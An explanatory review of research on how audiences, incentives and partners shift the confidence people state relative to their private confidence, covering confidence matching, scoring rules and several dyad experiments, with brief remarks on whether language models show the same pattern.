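# How social pressure changes the confidence people state, and whether language models show the same pattern

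## Private confidence, stated confidence and the effect of an audience

When people give an opinion, they usually show how sure they are through a number, a phrase such as "I think so" or their tone of voice. Listeners use these signals to decide whom to believe. Speakers know this, so they can state confidence to win an argument or calm someone down, as well as to describe their judgement.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her diagnosis is right. She tells a colleague "about 70 per cent". At a case conference, she tells a rival who favours another diagnosis that she is 90 per cent sure, because she wants her treatment plan to win. She tells her frightened patient "we know what this is". Her evidence and her opinion are the same in all three conversations. But she could have said the same words at the conference if the argument had reminded her of a test result she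 had underrated, and she had really become 90 per cent sure.

Private confidence, then, is a person's own estimate of the chance that their answer is right. Stated confidence is the number, rating or phrase that they give to someone else (psychologists often call it public confidence). The relation between them can be written as

s = f(p, c)

where s is stated confidence, p is private confidence and c is the context: who is listening, and what the speaker stands to gain or lose. If s changes when the audience changes, either the new context has moved p, or the speaker now turns the same p into a different s. The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, since developers train them partly on which answers people prefer.

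*Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* (Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues, 2020) describes stated confidence as a mapping from private confidence that depends on context. Its examples are a politician who defends a policy she doubts and an employee who is certain his manager is wrong but says so tentatively. In the experiment, 28 adults judged whether a field of dots was moving left or right, learned which of four partners they had on that trial, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence, by changing the share of dots that moved together, and the partner's usual level of confidence. Participants gave higher ratings when the evidence was stronger and when the partner was usually more confident, and there was no sign that either effect depended on the other. Since participants saw the partner's name only after they had judged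 the dots, the partner could not have changed what they saw.

Many findings are harder to classify as changes in private or stated confidence. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026), participants reported lower confidence when they decided for a group than when they decided for themselves. Of 316 participants, 241 said they felt more responsible in the group condition, but confidence also fell among those who felt no difference. A lower rating alone is equally consistent with a real loss of confidence and with more cautious reporting.

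### Calibration and sensitivity

Stated confidence can be judged separately on its calibration and its sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that level. Calibrated people who give a 70 per cent chance of being correct are correct 70 per cent of the time (Bang and Frith, 2017, *Making better decisions in groups*). Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, whatever their average confidence.

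Suppose the doctor makes ten diagnoses and later learns which were right. She tells her colleague her private confidence in each diagnosis, but adds 15 percentage points to each figure when speaking to her rival.

| Diagnoses | Right | Stated to the colleague | Stated to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 60% | 75% |
| 6 to 10 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 80% | 95% |
| All ten | 7 of 10 (70%) | 70% on average | 85% on average |

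The doctor's reports to the colleague are perfectly calibrated, but when she tells the rival she is 95 per cent sure, she is right only 80 per cent of the time. The rival can still tell her stronger diagnoses from her weaker ones, because she adds the same amount to every figure and so their order doesn't change.

We can measure sensitivity by pairing each of her seven right diagnoses with each of her three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right diagnosis has the higher confidence in 8 pairs and the lower in 3, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 13 out of 21, or 0.62, in both columns. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

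This figure equals the area under the type 2 ROC curve. To draw the curve, a researcher treats each confidence level in turn as the cut-off between "high" and "low", and plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer this area to a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy because, in theory, a general habit of giving high ratings does not affect it. They also describe a more extreme case than the doctor's, in which a person states 90 per cent confidence in every right answer and 80 per cent in every wrong one, but gets only 60 per cent right. She is poorly calibrated, but anyone who knew her habits could identify every error from her ratings.

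The added constant does harm here because the doctor started out calibrated. It would help someone who habitually understates their confidence. Bang and Frith report that people are often overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones, so a bias in either direction can exist before any audience appears. The bias can also be sincere, as in their example of a crime victim who honestly believes they remember a face and picks an innocent person from the line-up.

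Real speakers don't raise every rating by the same amount either, partly because the scale ends at 100 per cent. If the doctor added 40 points instead of 15, she would rate all ten diagnoses at 100 per cent and her sensitivity would vanish. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested how shifts in average confidence affect 17 measures by recoding the ratings in three existing datasets so that they leaned low or high. The area under the type 2 curve rose with average confidence, by about half a standard deviation. Dividing the area by the value that a standard model of perception predicts removed most of the effect. So when an audience raises average confidence and sensitivity appears to rise a little as well, the rise in sensitivity may be an artefact of the higher ratings.

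### Paying for an honest report

Researchers can try to elicit private confidence by rewarding people for reporting it honestly. They usually use the Brier score, which was introduced in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

If the doctor privately believes 0.7 and states 0.7, her penalty is 0.09 if she is right and 0.49 if she is wrong. Her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she states 0.9, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Retreating to 0.5 also costs her 0.25. In general

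expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

and since the speaker cannot do anything about the first term, the best policy is to make the second one zero by stating s = p. A payment rule is strictly proper if, for every possible private belief, stating that belief gives a strictly better expected result than stating anything else.

The score also shows that the doctor's exaggeration worsened only her calibration. Over her ten diagnoses, the average penalty is 0.20 for the reports to the colleague and 0.2225 for those to the rival. Fleming and Lau describe a standard way to split the score into the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration error, minus a credit for resolution, which is closely related to sensitivity. This gives 0.21 + 0 − 0.01 for the colleague and 0.21 + 0.0225 − 0.01 for the rival. The whole difference is calibration error, and it equals the square of the 0.15 that she added.

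All this assumes that the speaker cares about the score itself. A listener who rewards boldness removes the incentive to be truthful, and so does a contest with a single prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two forecasters believe that an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, and only the one with the better score wins anything. If both are honest, the 0.8 forecaster wins only when the event fails to happen, which she believes has a probability of 0.2. If she alone exaggerates and states a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, so she believes her chance of winning rises to 0.8. Stating 0.95 would raise her expected Brier penalty only from 0.16 to about 0.18, which doesn't matter to her if she only wants the prize.

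Some contestants do choose their forecasts strategically. Andrew Landgraf's model won a 2017 contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. He explained afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, with no element of chance, can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning.

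Groups can create a similar contest when they decide whom to follow. Under the highest-confidence rule, called maximum confidence slating in papers, the group adopts the answer of whoever states the most confidence. If everyone is calibrated and honest, this selects the answer most likely to be right. But if the doctor is 70 per cent confident and says 90, while a colleague honestly says 80, the group adopts the doctor's answer even though the colleague's is more likely to be right.

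In many laboratory studies of pairs, the more confident partner's answer becomes the joint answer, and participants are paid for its accuracy. They gain nothing by exaggerating for its own sake, but they still have a reason to adjust the confidence they state. If one of two equally skilled partners always states higher confidence, that person decides every case, including those where only the other was right, and the other's answers never count. This is probably one reason for confidence matching, in which partners' average stated confidence moves closer together. Partners may also want an equal say, as in equality bias, where people give two opinions almost equal weight even though one partner is more accurate.

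### Informational and normative influence

Social psychologists have long distinguished two ways in which other people change what someone says. In informational influence, a person takes another's view as evidence and changes their private judgement. In normative influence, the person changes what they say to suit a rule or an expectation but keeps their private judgement. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, apply this distinction to confidence. They cite Sherif (1935) for the idea that people in uncertain situations copy others because they assume the others are correct, and Asch (1951) for the idea that people conform to a group to gain acceptance, even against their private convictions.

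In the formula, informational influence changes p and normative influence changes f. If a respected colleague tells the doctor that the case looks very uncertain, she may conclude that it is harder than she thought, lower her private confidence to 55 per cent and order another scan. Or she may say "55 per cent" to avoid seeming arrogant, and skip the scan because she is as sure as before.

Social pressure can change people's private opinions and their public statements at the same time, and onlookers seem to expect this. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (2025), participants predicted how people who preferred a blue design would react when a popular speaker backed a yellow one. They expected private opinion to move somewhat towards yellow and public votes to move further. On average, they predicted that these people would vote for yellow while still privately favouring blue.

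### Signs of private confidence

The doctor's scan suggests that a researcher might tell private confidence from stated confidence by looking at what people do when their actions have no social consequences. Friedemann and colleagues use requests for more evidence. On a third of the trials in their experiments, participants who had given an answer and a confidence rating could look at an easier version of the same picture before making a final choice. Looking took only time, and someone who is already sure has little reason to do it.

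The measure tracks accuracy, but loosely. Participants asked for another look on about 45 per cent of the trials where their first answer was wrong and about 36 per cent of those where it was right. Some people asked on 1 per cent of trials and others on 99 per cent. Doubt alone is unlikely to explain such a wide spread, and patience and curiosity presumably also affect how often people ask. The measure is therefore much more reliable for comparing the same person in front of two different audiences than for comparing two people.

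Response time is another possible measure of private confidence, since people tend to be less sure of answers that took them longer. But slow answers also come from tiredness, distraction or care, so Bang and colleagues combined response time with the strength of the evidence. They fitted a statistical model to each participant's ratings, with a separate term for each partner, and then set the partner terms to zero to estimate what the person would have said without any social context. A quick decision about weak evidence and a slow decision about strong evidence could receive about the same confidence estimate, so response time alone would have been misleading. However, because the estimate is based on stated ratings, it still includes any reporting habit that a person has in every context.

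Pupil size is an attractive measure of confidence because people can hardly fake it. But the pupil also widens with mental effort, excitement and dim light, and facing a rival could increase both effort and excitement without changing a person's confidence.

The remaining method, paying people for their reports, looks the most direct because in theory a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to such a rule as the theory predicts. They told participants the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, then asked them to report that chance, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be. The payment rule was a variant of the Brier score in which the report sets the chance of winning $8. Economists favour this version because,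 in theory, it rewards honesty whatever a person's attitude to risk.

If the urn has an 80 per cent chance of being red, an honest report wins the prize 96 per cent of the time when it is red and 36 per cent when it is blue, or 84 per cent overall. A report of 70 per cent changes those figures to 91 and 51, and the overall chance to 83. Lowering the report by ten points therefore reduces the overall chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, worth eight cents, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue by 15 points. Participants who saw these numbers often gave false reports, which tended towards 50 per cent. Participants who did not see them gave fewer false reports, and their errors showed no systematic direction. A working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), put the error rate under full information above 40 per cent and found that only 15 per cent of participants were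 truthful throughout.

The distortion is large enough to hide a real result. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the details of the payment rule, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original, and this helped to explain who entered. When participants saw the details, the gap in stated confidence disappeared. A payment rule meant to reveal p is therefore part of the context c, and it can change the confidence people state, just as a rival or a patient can.

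## Partners who drift towards the same level of confidence

When two people have to settle on one answer, each needs to know what the other means by phrases like "pretty sure", and people mean different things by them. In *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, Bang (2015) asked 154 people how likely they are to be right when they use each of four everyday expressions. The average answers rose in the expected order, from "not so sure" through "pretty sure" and "sure" to "absolutely sure", but individuals gave quite different probabilities for the same phrase. A pair that follows whoever sounds surer may therefore follow the person who merely uses stronger words.

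Ideally, each partner would learn how often the other is right at each level of confidence. But that takes many decisions with known outcomes, and the other person is adjusting at the same time. Bang suggests that people take a shortcut. They can observe a partner's stated confidence but not their private confidence, so they copy how often the partner sounds sure or unsure, which results in confidence matching.

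### Why matching helps equals and can harm unequals

Suppose the doctor and a colleague read the same scans separately. Half of the scans look clear to the doctor, and she gets 90 per cent of those right. She guesses on the rest and gets 50 per cent right. The same is true of the colleague, but whether a scan looks clear to one of them doesn't depend on whether it looks clear to the other. Alone, each is right 70 per cent of the time.

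If both partners say "sure" for clear scans and "unsure" for guesses, they can follow whoever is more confident and toss a coin when they sound equally sure. On a quarter of the scans both are sure, and the pair is right 90 per cent of the time. On half of the scans only one is sure, and following that person also gives 90 per cent. On the last quarter both are guessing, which gives 50 per cent. Overall, the pair is right on 80 per cent of scans.

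Now suppose the colleague says "certain" when he is guessing and "absolutely certain" when the scan looks clear. He always sounds surer than the doctor, so they always adopt his answer and their accuracy falls back to 70 per cent. If they adjust their language until they use the stronger and weaker expressions equally often, their accuracy returns to 80 per cent, even though neither has become better at reading scans or more or less sure in private.

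The same adjustment can do harm when one partner is more accurate than the other. Suppose a senior doctor is right about 90 per cent of the scans that look clear to her and 70 per cent of the rest, while a trainee's figures are 70 and 50 per cent. If half of the scans look clear to each of them, the doctor averages 80 per cent alone and the trainee 60. If they match their stated confidence, each says "sure" half of the time.

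| Senior doctor | Trainee | Answer adopted | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (90%) | Sure (70%) | Coin toss | 80% |
| Sure (90%) | Unsure (50%) | Senior doctor's | 90% |
| Unsure (70%) | Sure (70%) | Trainee's | 70% |
| Unsure (70%) | Unsure (50%) | Coin toss | 60% |
| Average | | | 75% |

The senior doctor would do better alone. She and the trainee now use the same words equally often, but when she says "sure" she has a 90 per cent chance of being right, compared with 70 per cent for him. If both stated their true probabilities, the pair would be right 80 per cent of the time, and her average stated confidence would be 20 points higher than his, a difference that matching removes.

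Still, 75 per cent is much better than the 60 they would get if the trainee always sounded surer. If neither knows who is better, letting one person dominate gives them either 80 or 60 per cent, or 70 on average. Matching confidence gives 75 whichever of them is the expert, so it is sensible for two people who cannot judge their relative skill.

*Does interaction matter?* directly tests this reasoning. The researchers applied the highest-confidence rule to people's separate judgements in a visual task and compared the results with decisions that pairs reached by interacting. The rule was as accurate as interaction for partners of nearly equal reliability, but less accurate for unequal partners. Normalising the ratings, which is like matching people's confidence by arithmetic, made the rule work better for near-equals and worse for unequal partners.

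### Sixty pairs and a shared scale

Bang tested whether people match each other's confidence without being told to. Sixty male students at the University of Tehran did a visual task in pairs. Partners sat in a dark room with a screen between them and could not talk. On each trial they saw two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had a stronger contrast than the others, and they had to decide which display it was in. They answered by moving a marker left or right from the middle of a line. The side showed which display they chose, and the distance showed their confidence, from one step (unsure) to six (certain).

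In the social condition, the computer showed both answers, adopted the more confident one as the joint answer and told the pair which answers were right. If the partners disagreed with equal confidence, it chose at random. Participants were supposed to make the joint answers as accurate as possible. In the isolated condition, the same people did the task alone and received feedback only on their own answers. Each condition had 160 trials.

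Partners' average confidence was closer together in the social condition. The gap shrank by about three-quarters of the standard deviation of that change across pairs, a fairly large effect. After controlling for individual accuracy, the correlation between partners' average confidence was 0.28 when they worked alone and 0.69 when they worked together. Participants also tended to state more confidence on a trial if their partner had just done so, but only in the social condition.

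The gap in accuracy between partners grew from 5 to 7 percentage points, so their confidence didn't become more similar because they had become equally good at the task. They also weren't all raising their confidence to win the argument, since the average rating was 3.00 when they worked alone and 2.94 when they worked together.

It is also possible that any two people would give similar ratings if they used the same scale for the same pictures. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports a permutation test of this possibility, from an experiment with computer-generated partners. The researchers measured the gap in average confidence between each participant and their actual partner, then re-paired the participants at random 1,000 times and measured the gaps again. Almost none of the random sets of pairs had an average gap as small as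 the actual one. Bang's isolated condition also addresses this objection, because the same people rated the same pictures on the same scale and their ratings were less similar.

Another 30 pairs of male students, at Oxford, did only the social task, for 384 trials. Half the pairs used a continuous scale instead of six steps. Matching was about as strong in both groups as in Tehran, and over the longer session it weakened only slightly and only on some measures. Bang concludes that participants had changed how they turned private confidence into ratings, but Friedemann and colleagues have since found signs that private confidence itself can change when there is no feedback.

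### How much accuracy is at stake

The pairs' results alone don't reveal how well they would have done with different habits of speech. Bang estimated this with a model in which each person receives a noisy impression x of the difference in contrast between the two displays:

x = d + noise

Here d is the true difference, which is positive if the target is in the second display, and the noise has a standard deviation σ that varies from person to person. The model then uses cut-offs to turn x into one of the twelve possible responses. If x is above zero, the person chooses the second display, with a confidence that ranges from 1 when x is only just above zero to 6 when it is far above.

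Bang estimated σ from each participant's accuracy and set the cut-offs so that the model gave each response as often as the participant had. Moving the cut-offs makes a simulated person sound more or less confident without changing what they see. For any two people, the model gives the probability of every combination of responses. The pair's expected accuracy is the total probability of the combinations in which the highest-confidence rule picks a correct answer, plus half the probability of disagreements where both are equally confident.

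He calculated this accuracy for 51 levels of average confidence for each partner, from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.1. Many patterns of ratings have the same average, so for each average he used the pattern that spreads the ratings most evenly. In each of these patterns, the frequency of each rating is a fixed multiple of the frequency of the rating below it.

The model matches the two examples. Partners of similar accuracy do best when their average confidence is equal, and unequal partners do best when the more accurate one is more confident. A shared scale isn't enough by itself, though. If both partners always answer 6, they are perfectly aligned but settle every disagreement by chance.

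In the real pairs, the better partner was on average slightly more confident, but the gap in confidence did not reliably grow with the gap in accuracy (correlation 0.16). So the more similar the partners' accuracy, the closer they came to the best result possible for them under the model (correlation 0.68). Part of this could be an artefact, because a poor combination of confidence levels reduces accuracy less when partners are similar. After correcting for this and for ties, the correlation was still 0.52. The best and worst combinations differed by about 5 percentage points of accuracy for the most similar pairs and about 10 for the most unequal, so matching confidence reduced accuracy in these pairs, but only by a limited amount.

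### Confident and hesitant partners

In real pairs, both people adjust at once, so it is hard to see who is following whom. Bang therefore ran another experiment, with 38 male and female Oxford students, in which only the participant could adjust. Each student did 200 trials alone and then four blocks of 240 trials, each block with a different partner. The students believed that their partners were other students in the room, but all four were computer programs. The programs had either 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less visual noise than the participant, and gave either mostly low or mostly high ratings.

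Bang tested the students in two groups of 19, with slightly different settings for the partners' confidence. The table gives the average of the two groups.

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Partner's average confidence | Participant's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.76 |
| Less accurate, hesitant | 65% | 2.2 | 3.10 |
| Less accurate, confident | 66% | 4.3 | 3.63 |
| More accurate, hesitant | 80% | 2.2 | 2.73 |
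| More accurate, confident | 79% | 4.3 | 3.36 |

Matching helped when the less accurate partner was more confident, and did harm when the more accurate partner was already more confident, as in the example of the senior doctor and the trainee. Participants also matched more when it helped, moving towards their partner by an average of 0.43 of a step on the scale in those blocks, compared with 0.18 in the others. Bang takes this as evidence that people have some idea of when matching will work.

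The averages in the table partly support this. Participants stated less confidence when their partner was more accurate, whether the partner was confident or hesitant, and this gave the better partner more say. But they adjusted upwards much more readily than downwards, raising their ratings considerably with confident partners and hardly lowering them with a hesitant partner who was better than they were. With a hesitant partner who was worse, they became more confident, moving away from the partner's level. This change is useful because it gives the more accurate person more influence, but it is the opposite of matching. Practice might explain some of the general rise, since everyone did the solo trials first.

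### Matching without a rule that rewards it

In these experiments, the computer enforced the highest-confidence rule, but nobody enforces it in most conversations. Pescetelli and Yeung (2022) studied the same shift in average confidence without any joint decision in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. Participants did a visual task alone in the first and third phases. In the second, they saw a partner's answer and confidence, watched the partner revise both in real time, and then gave their own final answer.

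Confidence converged almost immediately, and accuracy improved slightly. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that alignment removes differences in confidence unrelated to the task, such as those due to personality or profession, and so makes the useful differences easier to see. In the first example, this happens when the colleague stops describing his guesses as "certain". However, they also suggest that some partners may look aligned because they were similar to begin with.

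Blanchard and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing who worked with whom. They screened 1,189 people and recruited 210 students whose confidence was generally high or low across different tasks, a tendency psychologists call trait confidence. Of the 105 pairs, 35 had two confident partners, 35 had two unconfident partners and 35 had one of each. The partners met on Zoom and answered general knowledge questions with two options, such as whether "orthodox" means religious or conventional. They rated their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent and received no feedback.

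Participants answered every question twice. In the isolated condition, they answered again on their own. In the passive condition, they saw their partner's answer and confidence for five seconds before answering again. In the active condition, they discussed the question and agreed on an answer, then separately rated their confidence in it. The gap between partners' ratings shrank by 6.8 percentage points in the passive condition and 5.8 in the active condition, but by only 0.3 in the isolated condition. Mixed pairs converged about as much as the others, so initial similarity between partners can't explain the convergence.

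This differs from the matching in Bang's experiments because it compares ratings on a single question before and after contact. Suppose one partner states 90 per cent on the first question and 50 on the second, and the other states 50 and then 90. Both average 70, so their averages already match, but they are 40 points apart on each question. If they talk and then both state 70 on both questions, they have matched completely by Blanchard and colleagues' measure, but their averages haven't changed.

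The two kinds of matching also affect the highest-confidence rule differently. Partners who follow this rule need the 40-point gaps to decide whose answer to adopt. Matching averages keeps those gaps and makes them easier to interpret, while matching on each question closes them. That does no harm if the partners have already used the gaps to choose an answer, but if the matching happens first, they can't apply the rule. Matching on each question can also have a simpler explanation than a wish to share a scale. In the active condition, both partners rated the same agreed answer after hearing the same arguments, so their ratings would probably have become more alike even without such a wish.

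The second answers were more accurate than the first in both conditions that allowed contact. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Pair | After seeing the partner's answer | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconfident partners | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| One of each | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Two confident partners | 5.9 | 10.4 |

Matching predicted these gains only in the passive condition, and only in pairs with at least one unconfident partner. Among those pairs, closing the confidence gap by ten more points went with a gain of about seven more points in accuracy. Even this result is weak, because the relationship was no stronger than in the isolated condition, where partners had no contact and any link with accuracy must have come from answering the same question twice. Blanchard and colleagues also had to cut each test from 22 questions to 10 because the scores were unreliable, and scores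 on the shorter tests were still not very reliable.

The two conditions should also be compared with care because, even before any contact, confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the passive condition (a correlation of 0.44) than in the active one (0.27), so partners' ratings contained more useful information there. The passive condition also always came first. But the larger gains that mixed and confident pairs made through discussion must have come from something other than matching. One possibility, which Blanchard and colleagues raise, is the quality of people's arguments, since a partner who can explain why an answer is right doesn't need to sound certain.

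### When both partners become more confident

When two partners' confidence converges, the less confident one typically raises theirs by more than the other lowers theirs, according to work by Schneider and colleagues (2024) that Blanchard and colleagues cite. Similarly, Bang's participants raised their confidence when paired with confident programs but did not lower it when paired with hesitant ones.

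A pair can become overconfident when the hesitant partner moves further than the confident one. Suppose two people are each right 70 per cent of the time, but one states 80 per cent confidence on average and the other 60. If they meet at 70, their confidence matches their accuracy. If the hesitant partner rises by 16 points and the confident one falls by only 4, they meet at 76, and both overstate their accuracy by 6 points. Each might take the other's similar confidence as a sign that their own is accurate.

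In Blanchard and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose by about 3 to 4 points after participants saw a partner's answer and by about 2 to 4 points after discussion. Accuracy rose by more, so these pairs did not become overconfident. In the passive condition, they were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time but stated an average confidence of 72 to 75 per cent, so they would have been better calibrated if their confidence had risen further.

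Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Make Collective Decisions*, reanalysed an experiment in which 29 pairs of men who knew each other made 256 visual judgements. When partners disagreed, they saw each other's confidence ratings, and one of them, chosen at random, gave the joint answer. Fifteen of the pairs could also talk before the joint answer was given. Participants became more confident over the session, but no better at spotting the target. The pairs who talked stated higher confidence overall. Their confidence also seemed to rise faster, although the difference in rate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

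Mahmoodi and colleagues call this confidence escalation and compare it to an experiment by Shergill and colleagues (2003), in which two people took turns pressing on each other's finger. Each was told to match the force they had just felt, but the force quickly increased, apparently because people underestimate how hard they are pressing. Partners in a conversation may similarly underestimate how sure they already sound, and respond to a confident remark with a slightly more confident one.

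The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because every participant had some contact with a partner. People may simply grow surer as a task becomes familiar. In Bang's first experiment, which included a solo condition, participants were no more confident with a partner than without one. His pairs could not talk, however, so conversation may still raise confidence.

Escalation also makes confidence ratings harder to use. Mahmoodi and colleagues trained a simple learning program to make joint decisions from each pair's ratings. For every combination of ratings, the program kept a value V for each possible answer and updated the value of the answer it chose after each trial:

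new V = old V + α(r − old V)

where r is 1 if the chosen answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and α controls how fast the program learns. When the same combination came up again, it chose the answer with the higher value.

For the pairs who only saw each other's ratings, the program was more accurate than the better partner alone and about as accurate as the real pair. For the pairs who also talked, it was no better than the better partner and clearly worse than the real pair. Across both groups, it tended to gain less from pairs whose confidence had risen more (correlation −0.41). This is probably because a rating of 4 meant less late in the session than at the start, so what the program had learned went out of date, even though its learning was restarted in each third of the session. The researchers suggest that the real pairs had some sense of the escalation and discounted it.

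Language models can be overconfident on difficult and unfamiliar problems. Blanchard and colleagues propose that a human partner with a suitable level of trait confidence could correct for this by adding some useful doubt, but they did not test the idea. Confidence matching could work against it. Of Bang's four programs, the one most like an overconfident model was less accurate than the participant but gave very high confidence ratings. Participants raised their confidence more with this partner than with any other, from 2.76 to 3.63. Someone who reacted to a language model in the same way would become overconfident too, instead of correcting the model. But Bang's participants thought they were working with a fellow student, and they may have responded differently if they had known their partner was a machine.

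## Does the private judgement move, or only the report?

We can't tell from ratings alone whether partners who begin to sound similarly confident have also changed their private confidence. Three groups of researchers have looked for other signs of a change, and their results don't agree.

### Learning from a partner and deciding with one

Friedemann and colleagues predicted that a partner's confidence would change people's private confidence when they got no feedback, but only their stated confidence when they got feedback and made a joint decision. People who never learn whether they were right can treat a partner's doubt as a sign that the task is hard. Those who get feedback after every answer already know how hard it is, but the highest-confidence rule still gives them a reason to adjust their ratings.

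Two online experiments had 29 and 59 participants. Each participant did two sessions, two to seven days apart, in which they judged pictures (for example, which of two boxes held more dots) and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent. On two-thirds of the trials, they then saw a partner's answer and confidence. On the rest, they could ask for more evidence. They didn't know which kind of trial it was when they gave their first rating. The two sessions differed in three ways.

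| | No-feedback session | Joint session |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None | After every trial, plus a summary every 25 trials |
| Decision on partner trials | Each person's own | Set by the highest-confidence rule |
| Payment on partner trials | For accuracy and a good Brier score | For the accuracy of the joint answer |

Each session had two partners, one after the other. Participants believed that these were earlier participants who had done about as well as they had in practice. In fact, a program generated the partners' confidence c from the formula

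c = 50 + 50 × (a + 0.8 × (q − 0.5) + e)

where q is the partner's chance of being right on that trial, e is a small random error, and a is 0.1 for the hesitant partner and 0.6 for the confident one. Since q averaged 0.8, the hesitant partner's confidence centred on 67 per cent and the confident partner's on 92. When q rose by ten percentage points, both partners' confidence rose by four, so their ratings were equally informative and only the average level differed.

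Participants stated more confidence with the confident partner in both sessions, by 7.4 and 7.5 points in the joint sessions of the two experiments and by 4.5 and 5.7 points in the no-feedback sessions. They rated their right answers only about 5 points higher than their wrong ones, so changing partners affected ratings, on the whole, at least as much as being right or wrong did. Sensitivity, measured by the area under the type 2 curve, was about the same with either partner (0.66 or 0.67).

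Requests for evidence followed a different pattern. In the no-feedback sessions, participants tended to ask for evidence more often when they had the hesitant partner, as we would expect if they had become less sure. In the joint sessions, they asked slightly less often with that partner. Friedemann and colleagues conclude that private confidence changed in the no-feedback sessions, while in the joint sessions people mainly changed what they reported.

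### How much the requests for evidence can show

The conclusion depends on a difference between the sessions, and the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks. For the first experiment, the paper gives F(1, 28) = 4.8 and p < .01, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The same error affects two results in an analysis of session order, where the correct values are about 0.02 and 0.03. In the second experiment, the difference between the sessions was only a trend (p = 0.08). Within each type of session, the partner had no significant effect on requests in either experiment (p = 0.09 and 0.10 without feedback, and 0.25 and 0.41 in the joint sessions).

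The two experiments pointed the same way, so it would be too harsh to count all of these results as failures. Combining their p-values with Stouffer's method gives about 0.02 for the no-feedback sessions and 0.007 for the difference between the sessions. This is reasonable evidence that private confidence moved when people had no feedback.

The evidence that private confidence stayed the same in the joint sessions is much weaker. Participants had only 32 chances to ask for evidence with each partner, and they asked about 39 per cent of the time. For someone with a constant 39 per cent chance of asking, luck alone would produce differences between partners with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which is more than the 9-point difference between right and wrong answers. A modest change in private confidence could easily have gone unnoticed.

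Friedemann and colleagues also compared trials on which people stated the same confidence to different partners. Suppose a participant changes only her words, adding four points to her private confidence with the confident partner and subtracting four with the hesitant one. When she says "75", she is privately 71 per cent sure with the confident partner and 79 per cent sure with the hesitant one. She should therefore ask for further evidence more often with the confident partner. But if her private confidence has moved along with her words, she is equally sure with both partners when she says "75" and should ask equally often.

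In the joint sessions of both experiments, participants who stated the same confidence asked for more evidence with the confident partner. The no-feedback sessions showed no reliable difference, and the contrast between the two kinds of session was significant in both experiments. This is the best evidence in the paper that people changed how they reported their confidence.

But this result is not independent of the earlier one, because if ratings rise with a confident partner while requests stay the same, requests at any given rating must differ. A measure too crude to detect changes in private confidence would also produce this gap. However, it would do so in both sessions, and the gap without feedback should be about 60 to 75 per cent as large as in the joint sessions, in proportion to the smaller change in ratings. The actual gap was close to zero, so a crude measure is unlikely to be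 the whole explanation.

A harder problem is that feedback, the decision rule and the payment all changed together. The Brier score paid people for stating their true confidence, while the joint session paid them for whatever made the pair most accurate. The payment alone could explain why ratings stayed closer to private confidence in the no-feedback sessions. We can also learn little from the joint sessions about normative influence in Asch's sense, because participants had a financial reason to match their partner whether or not they cared what their partner thought of them.

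Session order gives some support to the idea that feedback matters. In the first experiment, where both sessions used the dot task, the predicted pattern was stronger among people who did the no-feedback session first. People who did the feedback session first presumably already knew how good they were at the task, so they had less to learn from a partner. In the second experiment, where each session used a different task, the order made no detectable difference.

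After the no-feedback sessions, participants rated the two partners as almost equally accurate, at 5.8 and 5.9 out of 10 in the first experiment and 6.0 and 6.1 in the second, even though they noticed that one was more confident. This result fits less well with the idea that people take a partner's confidence as a sign that the task is easy, because they should then also think that the more confident partner is doing better. Their private confidence may have moved for some other reason.

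### Four partners in a brain scanner

Bang and colleagues assumed that people can change the confidence they report while their private confidence stays the same, and looked for the brain activity involved. In their experiment, a partner's confidence gave participants little reason to revise their own. The four simulated partners were all as accurate as the participant and differed only in how confident they usually were, which participants learned in a training session. In the scanner, the partner was chosen at random on each trial, so the partner's identity gave no information about the dots the participant had just seen. By contrast, a colleague who always sounds doubtful might persuade the doctor that scans are hard to read in general.

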